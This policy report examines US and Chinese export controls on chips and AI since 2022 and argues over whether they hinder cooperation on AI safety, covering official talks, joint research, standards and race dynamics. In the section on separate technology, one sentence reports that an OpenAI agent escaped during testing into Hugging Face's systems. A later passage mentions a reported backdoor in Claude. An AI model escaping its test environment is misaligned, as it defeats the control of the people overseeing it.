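# US–China Decoupling in Chips and AI and Its Effect on Cooperation over AI Safety and Governance

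## What has been restricted, and what cooperation means here

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and since October 2022 each has restricted what the other can obtain from its technology industry. The US government limits sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Chinese government limits exports of minerals that chipmakers need, and in October 2026 it proposed limiting exports of AI technology too. This is usually called decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade, investment, research and technology ties between two economies.

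Over the same period, the two governments have begun to treat some dangers of advanced AI as shared. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Officials and researchers disagree about whether, and how much, the restrictions hinder this cooperation.

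### How chip controls work

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The American company Nvidia designs most of the processors that can do many of these operations at once, and the developer of a leading model needs many thousands of them. The processing power they supply is called "compute". In a guest post for the Internet Governance Project, two doctoral students at the University of Manchester name computing devices, networks, data and software as the foundations of AI. They write that Washington has concentrated on the devices because US leaders regard the chip supply chain as a bottleneck. Advanced chips are easier to restrict than software or research findings, which can cross a border in seconds, because chips are physical goods that few firms can design or make, and most of those firms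 rely on American tools or know-how.

An export control forbids anyone to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain places or users without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS describes each item by its technical performance, names the destinations that require a licence, and states how officials will treat applications. Exporters should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while officials weigh each sale under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore make a chip much easier or harder to sell without taking it off the control list. The rules also cover resale from a third country, transfers inside one, and many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so a processor made in Taiwan and bound for Shanghai can need a US licence.

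BIS also restricts particular customers. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled US items without a licence. BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, in 2019. The list restricts the transfer of items, so an American may still meet Huawei's engineers or buy its products if no controlled goods or know-how pass to the company. The Treasury's SDN ("Specially Designated Nationals") list is much stricter. Americans must freeze any property of a listed party that they hold and may do almost no business with that party, including services. This difference can determine whether a Chinese participant may take part in a scientific conference or standards committee, though both systems exempt some published research and standards work.

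### From the first controls to the H200

BIS released its first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). They covered advanced processors, computers that contain them, and equipment for making chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard processors for training AI models, were among the restricted products. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, less capable versions that fell outside the limits.

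The October 2023 update closed that route. Its main chip rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to a trade-law firm's summary, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023). From that day the controls also covered Chinese companies' sites outside China. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024), published in the Federal Register on 5 December 2024, extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor that supplies it with data.

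The Biden administration's last and largest step was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in its final week and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the first US export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the control applied to "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

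In May 2025 the Trump administration changed course, announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, in April, but reversed that decision in July. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its end-user controls to affiliates of listed companies, bringing in many firms not named on any list. It then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

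The most important relaxation came on 15 January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule draws its line with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations that a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. The H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. The new policy covers chips below 21,000, provided that their memory bandwidth is also under 6,500 gigabytes a second. An applicant must certify, among other things, that:

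- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the sale will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them;
- a US-based laboratory, independent of the parties, will test the chips before they leave the country;
- the buyer will screen remote users of the chips, so that prohibited parties cannot log in from elsewhere.

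The looser rule applies only to chips sent directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, as does a dealer who wants to resell them to China from a third country. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese developers could often rent chips they could not buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS repeated this position in 2014, and companies built businesses on it. One of them, the Singapore firm Megaspeed, served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is also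 suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using third-country data centres to get round the limits on physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official name for all AI since September 2026, and in US documents it does not mean AI beyond human ability.) The press release also attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

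Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the rule works. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals the TPP of about 760 H200 chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a new model. Capacity across linked data centres counts together, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the work. A later change of use can also trigger the requirement for chips bought earlier for another purpose. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. *US curbs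 China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

Under the rule, exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips unusually likely to be diverted. Companies with a US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports.

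In the third part, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights. Nobody had enforced the weights control, so removing it changed little in practice, but the American system now rests on controlling hardware and access to hardware. The new rule is "interim final", which means it binds before the public has commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change. China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November by warning of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

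### Models and the distillation dispute

Washington's restrictions on access to models have been less settled. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction.

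The larger dispute is over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can do this without stealing the stronger model's weights, by sending it many questions and training on the answers, which saves much of the time and compute otherwise needed. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of doing this systematically: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The alleged methods included buying subscriptions in bulk and using a grey market of intermediaries that hide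 where requests come from.

The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, but objected to its scale, its concealment and the breach of American companies' terms of use. They also called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Proof of the traffic would show that distillation took place, but would not settle this much stronger claim, which depends on how much the Chinese models owe to their developers' own work. The accusation matters for relations between the two countries whether or not it is true. Unlike the dispute over chips, which concerns what Americans may sell, it concerns alleged misconduct by named Chinese laboratories, including some whose researchers would have to take part in any serious joint work on safety.

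### What China restricts

China's older lever is its control over mineral exports. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced that month's chip rules, China's commerce ministry said it would in principle stop approving exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chipmaking and weapons. The ministry's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), issued on 9 November, suspended that part of the 2024 order until 27 November 2026. Separate rules govern rare earths, metals essential for strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. China began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced far broader controls, which covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material and required case-by-case review of exports for use in advanced chips. It suspended the October controls for a year in November 2025, as part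 of the same trade truce in which Washington shelved its rule on affiliates.

China has also chosen to keep American chips out. In the summer of 2025, just after the US government agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. The authorities then discouraged large technology companies from buying Nvidia products. Beijing wants its companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers, so some of the fall in the chip trade would probably have happened even under looser American rules.

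Like Washington, Beijing puts individual companies on export control lists. On 22 June 2026, its commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American entities (China Daily, *China adds 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). That same month, the US Commerce Department held off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to the Shenzhen WTO Affairs Center's weekly trade bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

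The newest Chinese measure concerns AI itself. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with permission. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that 23 of the 40 additions are in AI. Of the 40, 14 are in the prohibited category and 26 in the restricted one. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for defence and critical infrastructure. It would restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters (weights) and models with certain world-leading capabilities. Chan names two existing Chinese models above that size, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max.

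The exceptions are wide. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Beijing wants to oversee the transfer of a model to someone else's servers. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but AsiaOne reports that exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

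Accounts of China's motive for the proposed controls differ. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) relays the official position that the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia whom Chan quotes, sees it as a response to Western restrictions. The commerce ministry also said controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and it mentioned systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. American officials worry about the same kind of system. An export control can therefore be both a move in the rivalry and a safety measure.

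### Four kinds of cooperation

"Cooperation on AI safety" covers activities that have little in common except their subject, and a chip rule can stop one of them while leaving another untouched. Four need separate treatment:

- Official talks are meetings and standing arrangements between the two governments, such as the incident channel agreed in September 2026.
- Joint research is work on AI safety by people from both countries: papers written together, shared tests of models, and the unofficial dialogues in which experts meet without government negotiators.
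- Technical standards are common definitions, test methods and engineering requirements, which specialists from companies and institutes negotiate in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.
- Global frameworks are declarations, agreements and institutions open to many countries, in which the United States and China may both take part or may back competing projects.

No American or Chinese rule forbids the two governments from talking. If chip controls reduce official talks, they do so through politics. One side may cancel a meeting in protest, demand relief from the controls as a condition of an agreement, or come to doubt the other's sincerity. Global frameworks also depend on political choices. Joint research and standards work face both political and legal pressures. A researcher may need a licence to share controlled know-how, a university lawyer may advise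 against a project with a listed company, and a conference may turn away a participant because of the SDN list. These legal effects can last even when relations improve, because the regulations remain in force until they are amended.

The Internet Governance Project post divides technological decoupling into declining collaboration, declining dependence and diverging paths of development, and it counts the fall in joint research projects under the first. That is a reasonable way to describe a relationship, but it makes "decoupling reduces joint research" true by definition. Whether decoupling affects cooperation can be tested only if the cause is the set of restrictions that governments imposed and the effect is joint work on the risks of AI, with separate evidence for each.

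### What "cost" means, and why it is hard to see

The cost of the restrictions, in this sense, is the difference between the cooperation that would have happened without them and the cooperation that did happen. In symbols,

cost = C(without restrictions) − C(with restrictions),

where C stands for the amount of one kind of cooperation over a given period. Suppose that two governments held four meetings a year before a new chip rule and two a year after it. It is tempting to put the cost at two. If worsening relations would have reduced the meetings to three in any case, the cost is one. If they would have fallen to one, and the rule brought a reluctant party to the table, the cost is minus one: the restriction produced a meeting. The definition leaves that possibility open, as it should, since some analysts argue that chip controls make an agreement more likely. It also leaves aside whether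 the restrictions are worth having on other grounds, such as military security.

Researchers can observe how much the United States and China have cooperated on AI safety under the restrictions, but they have to infer how much the two would have cooperated without them. Economists usually handle this problem by comparing many similar cases, some with the policy and some without. Here there is only one pair of countries, and no comparable case in which the United States kept selling its chips freely.

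Comparing cooperation before and after the chip controls doesn't isolate their effect either, because US–China rivalry came before the controls and helped to cause them. The US National Security Strategy called for deeper cooperation with China in 2010, but by 2017, five years before the first broad chip rule, the US government was describing China as a strategic competitor. That rivalry could also have reduced cooperation directly, so cooperation could have shrunk as the controls tightened even if the controls had no effect on it.

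Officials also choose when to impose restrictions. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If governments tend to delay restrictions when talks are going well and impose them when relations are already bad, restrictions will coincide with bad relations even where they did nothing to worsen them. A government could also announce a measure just before a summit to have something to trade away, and the measure would then appear to have brought about the summit.

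Restrictions can be partly or briefly in effect. The AI Diffusion Rule was law for nearly two years without being enforced, and the rule on affiliates operated for about six weeks. The H200 chip remained under control while its licensing policy reversed. Studies could therefore give three different dates for when matters got worse, depending on whether they measure published rules, chips delivered, or how hostile Chinese officials consider American policy.

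Cooperation is also hard to count. Governments keep much of what is said in talks secret, and a meeting may achieve nothing. The most important losses may go unrecorded, such as a paper that two researchers never proposed because one of them expected trouble with a university's lawyers, or an invitation that an organiser decided not to send. Better evidence comes from cases where someone with direct knowledge gave the reason at the time, as when a government suspends a dialogue and names the grievance, or a conference publishes the legal rule under which it is refusing papers. Such cases are few, and they overrepresent dramatic events relative to gradual changes, but they show the effect of a restriction without requiring a guess about what would have happened without it.

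## The case that restrictions cost cooperation

The Chinese government, scholars at Tsinghua University and several Western critics of US policy argue that technology restrictions reduce cooperation on AI safety. The government makes the broadest claim because it treats access to technology as part of AI governance.

### The Chinese government's position

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) in the same month as the second round of US chip rules. The initiative calls for safety tests graded by risk and for AI that always stays under human control. It also opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

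A month later Liu Bochao, an official at China's industry ministry, explained the reasoning at a seminar in Beijing. According to Global Times' *China-proposed Global AI Governance Initiative receives positive feedback* (2023), Liu called common development the first step towards governing AI together and asked how countries could "proceed to joint governance" if "barriers and mistrust already persist in the development process". In March 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi criticised "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies. Wang argued that this approach to AI would "undercut humanity's ability to tackle risks and challenges", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

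Later statements follow the same pattern. In January 2025, after the AI Diffusion Rule, a ministry spokesman paired China's governance proposals with a call for "connectivity without decoupling", China Daily reported. China's global action plan for AI, released in Shanghai that July, proposed a new international body for cooperation. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, compared development and security to the two wings of a bird. Sun asked countries both to break "resource bottlenecks" and to work together against the misuse of AI.

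In the Chinese view, chips and AI safety are a single subject, and a government that withholds chips has already broken one of the rules it is supposed to be discussing. An American negotiator may treat the two as separate.

These statements show what Beijing wants, but they are weak evidence that restrictions have the effect it describes. A government that wants chips has good reason to warn that withholding them endangers everyone. Beijing's reaction to the November 2026 rule on remote access was also narrower than its principles, since neither the foreign ministry nor the commerce ministry threatened the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the rule coercion that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on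 remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked Washington to return to consultation.

### Scholars and Western critics

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is the main academic home of this view in China. In a speech at the Paris AI summit, which the centre reported in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the former vice foreign minister described years of American efforts to block China's technological progress as "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the centre's deputy director, Xiao (2026), faults Washington for expanding sanctions and export controls while saying it wants to discuss shared risks, and Beijing for asking for substantive talks without publishing an agenda for them.

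The technology analyst Paul Triolo makes the most forceful Western statement of this case in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He argues that US policy has blocked an international regime for AI safety and will continue to do so, because no set of rules can work globally without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. His prediction has held up poorly, since in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel while most of the chip controls were still in force. But an incident channel is much less than the regime Triolo had in mind, so restrictions may still limit how far cooperation goes, even if they don't prevent it.

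Taken together, these writers describe five ways in which a restriction could reduce cooperation. They can operate separately, and each predicts something different.

### Distrust

Suppose an American proposes an international limit on training very powerful models. If both countries accepted it today, it would also preserve the American lead in AI. A Chinese official has to judge whether the proposal is meant to improve safety or to protect that lead, and the proposer's view of restrictions on chip exports to China is one of the few clues.

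That official has some historical grounds for suspicion. Triolo traces the US controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of managing dangerous AI by controlling the hardware it needs. AI safety researchers developed it as a way to prevent misuse by anyone, and in 2021 and 2022 people in and around the US government narrowed it to China.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that both warned of AI's grave dangers and called for stricter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against fear-mongering and confrontation, according to *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, thinks Beijing wants an equal role in setting standards. Some American officials want to deny it that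 role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in spring 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which quotes Bessent's post, also describes how the US AI Action Plan affected debate inside China. The US government released the plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, in July 2025, while Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The testimony is useful, but the complaint was about a declared aim, which Washington could have announced without restricting chips.

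If restrictions breed distrust in this way, Chinese officials should respond worse to a safety proposal from a supporter of chip controls than to the same proposal from Singapore or the United Nations. They should also respond better after Washington relaxes a rule. Treating all such proposals alike, or rejecting them for an unrelated reason such as national sovereignty, would count against the idea. The evidence from September 2026 is mixed. Ten days after the ministry rebuked Amodei, Xi Jinping used a White House summit to urge safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Beijing made its own proposal despite its suspicion of an American one.

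Some Americans reply that there was never any trust to lose. A Washington Examiner commentary, *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, calls direct cooperation with China on catastrophic risks an illusion and endorses the view that only a clear American lead will keep people safe. Fu Ying answers that China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement on AI risk from the first AI safety summit in 2023, and that its scientists broadly agree with their foreign colleagues. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share solutions even with an adversary. This is a good answer to the charge of illusion, but if a common interest is enough to produce cooperation without trust, then damage to trust matters less than the people who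 make this argument suppose.

### Linkage

Linkage means making cooperation on one matter depend on concessions in another, and it doesn't require distrust. A Chinese negotiator could fully trust an American safety proposal and still withhold agreement to get a concession in return.

Chinese officials seldom state such a condition openly, although Liu's question in 2023 came close. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) appeared a few weeks before the September summit. Xiao suggests a modest condition, that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Triolo would go further and have Washington ease controls on chips for inference (running a trained model) to build confidence.

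If linkage is correct, China will postpone or cancel AI talks soon after a new restriction, give the restriction as its reason, and return once Washington has conceded something. Talks that continue while restrictions tighten are evidence against linkage, and so is a suspension over Taiwan. The November rule is a fair test, and so far the prediction has not held, but only a few weeks have passed, and the record of talks since 2022 is better evidence.

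An obvious objection is that if Beijing really thinks advanced AI endangers China, it hurts itself by refusing to talk, so Washington can simply wait. The Chinese reply is that development and security can't be separated, so a government denied the first has no reason to accept rules on the second. That explains why China might refuse a broad agreement, particularly one that limited how much compute a country may use, but not why it would refuse an emergency telephone line, which requires very little and uses no chips. If China does tie cooperation to chip restrictions, the restrictions should therefore affect ambitious agreements much more than simple ones.

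The case may also weaken with time. In Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. As Chinese chips improve, Beijing gains less from having the controls relaxed, so it has less reason to hold up talks to get that concession.

### Lost contact

People who work on AI safety need to know how laboratories in the other country build and test their models, and they learn much of this by meeting. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to interact directly. Xiao wants meetings, online or in third countries, that people could join in good faith without political trouble for themselves or their employers, and without making later travel harder.

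US lists of restricted organisations add a legal risk. By mid-2025 they included several leading Chinese AI organisations, and according to Triolo this complicated those organisations' participation in international conferences. Triolo also describes a safety meeting in Singapore that year which drew representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and the American think tank RAND, as well as Chinese scientists and academics, but none of China's leading AI companies. Triolo does not claim that the lists kept these companies away, and they may have had other reasons not to attend.

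Comparing listed organisations with similar unlisted ones would help separate the effect of the lists from other causes. If listing matters, researchers at listed organisations should disappear from joint papers and meetings sooner than those at unlisted ones. An equal decline in both groups would point to a broader cause, such as visas or Beijing's own rules on travel.

The best evidence against this path comes from Xiao, one of its proponents. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (May 2026), Xiao wrote that unofficial dialogues had continued quietly for years despite the tension. They covered subjects including loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological risks, and participants had worked on agreeing what basic terms mean. Xiao's two articles are consistent if ordinary contact among working researchers has shrunk while a small circle of regular delegates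 keeps meeting. Xiao also describes a problem called the "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the newest knowledge about AI risks, while governments hold the power to act on it. The number of dialogues could stay the same for years even if the engineers who know the most about the newest models attend none of them.

### Separate technology

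Two countries that use the same chips, software and models can run the same safety test and compare results. If they build separate systems, they may have to write each test twice and then argue about whether the versions measure the same thing. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Divergence without divorce*, warn of parallel systems "with shrinking bridges between them" that would harm innovation and safety. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) describes a similar future of incompatible "sovereign" technologies.

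The US and Chinese technology sectors show some signs of separating. Huawei has built a system from hundreds of its own Ascend processors to make up for the weakness of each one. On 30 April 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission tightened its rules on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested sharply, according to Zhang (2026). The decision has little direct effect on AI models, but it shows that shared testing can become a target of restrictions.

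Safety researchers can currently download and examine many Chinese models, which suggests that this path is not yet important. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Wei and Zhan found that China still relies heavily on American work in basic AI techniques, while the United States relies on China in robotics. Xiao describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it.

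Chen and Chen themselves do not expect a clean break, and one of their examples is weak. They say the United States risks driving developers away by limiting access to TensorFlow and PyTorch, two programming frameworks for AI, but both are open source and anyone can download them. Separate technology is mostly a forecast for now, and the better reply to the objection concerns the future. MacCarthy argues that cross-border use of models cannot last without security guarantees, because American authorities are moving towards a ban on Chinese models and Chinese authorities have told users to avoid Anthropic's. China's draft export controls would also restrict that use, since AsiaOne reported that they would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology.

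### Racing

If each government believes that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI will dominate the other, each has a reason to skip precautions that take time. Rendall and colleagues apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. They argue that developing AGI without regard for safety is quicker than developing it safely, so a race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and staff away from it. Secrecy also grows, which makes public debate harder, and joint safety research becomes much harder. In this account, chip controls matter as a signal, because a government that restricts chips to preserve its lead suggests to its rival that the lead is worth having.

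Rendall and colleagues cite a working paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors for the claim about joint research. Transformer bases much of its article on the same paper. Rendall and colleagues also cite Triolo several times. The Western critics of the race are a fairly small group who draw on one another, so their agreement should count for less than the same number of independent findings.

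Critics of the restrictions also argue that "race" is the wrong word. A race has one winner, but Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) denies that either country can achieve true dominance. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes four kinds of competition: a simple race to a benchmark; an arms race; a race to innovate, which can have many winners; and an endless contest to get developers and customers onto one's own platform. It argues that Washington is investing in the first two while China increasingly competes in the others.

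The critics also doubt that China is racing towards AGI. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most detailed national plan for AI, never mentions AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, as a serious state programme would have to. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This evidence has weakened since Transformer published it in May 2026. By September, Xiao had reported that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai had both discussed AGI in public, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to the best American models. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may not be racing yet but could start if it becomes convinced that the United States is.

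The idea of an AI arms race may have spread so widely, even if it is misleading, because it is useful to AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls it "a critical asset for US AI firms". When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety testing of powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri argues that a country that drops its safeguards would lose them permanently and gain only a few months' lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.

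If chip controls fuel a race, we would expect safety rules to weaken as the controls tighten, and officials and companies to cite the rival country as the reason. The California campaign fits that prediction, but much of what happened in 2026 does not. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, and in July Xi devoted one of the four parts of a major speech to AI safety.

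The link between chip controls and racing is also weaker than the critics suggest. Transformer reports that Amodei wanted tighter controls so that the United States would win the race. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought it would win by selling abroad, so that the world ran on American technology. Both men believed in the race, so lifting the controls might leave it unchanged.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the most serious argument in favour of racing. He argues that a country with "a healthy lead" can use part of it for safety by slowing down at the critical moment, while one that is level with its rival cannot. On this view, controls that widen the lead make precautions more likely. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if China accepts defeat without attacking first, and if the winner then chooses to use its lead for safety. They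 see little sign that the Trump administration would. The argument is hard to settle because it depends on how a future US government would behave in conditions no government has faced, though researchers can use formal models of races to work out when a larger lead should help.

### Whether distrust causes the restrictions

All five paths begin with a restriction, but distrust can also lead to restrictions. MacCarthy thinks fear comes first. US officials restricted access to some American models partly because they suspected that people in China would use them to attack American infrastructure, and China's leaders have the same fear about the United States. Xiao describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

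If restrictions cause distrust, a government that wants cooperation should lift some of them first. But if the restrictions result from distrust, lifting them changes little, because the distrust remains and will lead to new ones. MacCarthy proposes starting with cooperation on safety and using it to reduce restrictions. Independent auditors would test every model, including open Chinese ones, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and models that passed could circulate in both countries.

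Timing can help show whether restrictions cause distrust or distrust causes restrictions. If a restriction causes distrust, relations should worsen after it without any new accusation, and recover when it ends. If distrust is the cause, an incident or accusation should come first. In the summer of 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Americans accused Chinese companies of distillation and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry then accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Suspicion had led to a threatened restriction, and the threat produced more suspicion before any sanctions were imposed. By mid-September, the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) described each country as seeing the other as the problem.

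Xiao calls this a cycle of escalation. If so, some of the distrust that follows a new rule would have arisen without it. Xiao's recommendations fit that reading, since none requires Washington to lift its existing chip controls. They include regular meetings of technical experts, named emergency contacts and no new restrictions just before talks.

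## The case that safety work can be kept apart from the chip contest

Many Americans who want to talk to China about AI would, like Xiao, keep the existing chip controls. They favour insulation, which means keeping talks on shared risks separate from disputes over trade and technology. They argue that a government can refuse to sell its rival advanced chips and still warn it of a dangerous accident, because the warning would not help the rival catch up.

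This view assumes that both governments will keep safety work separate from the chip contest even when relations are poor. It also assumes that people can share knowledge about making AI safe without also sharing knowledge about making it more powerful. If the second assumption is false, goodwill won't help much, since every exchange on safety would slightly undermine the purpose of the chip controls.

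### Talking while restricting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, is the most prominent holder of this view. Before the September 2026 summit he said the United States was open to discussing "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. In a speech in New York on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (Reuters, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In the same speech he said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

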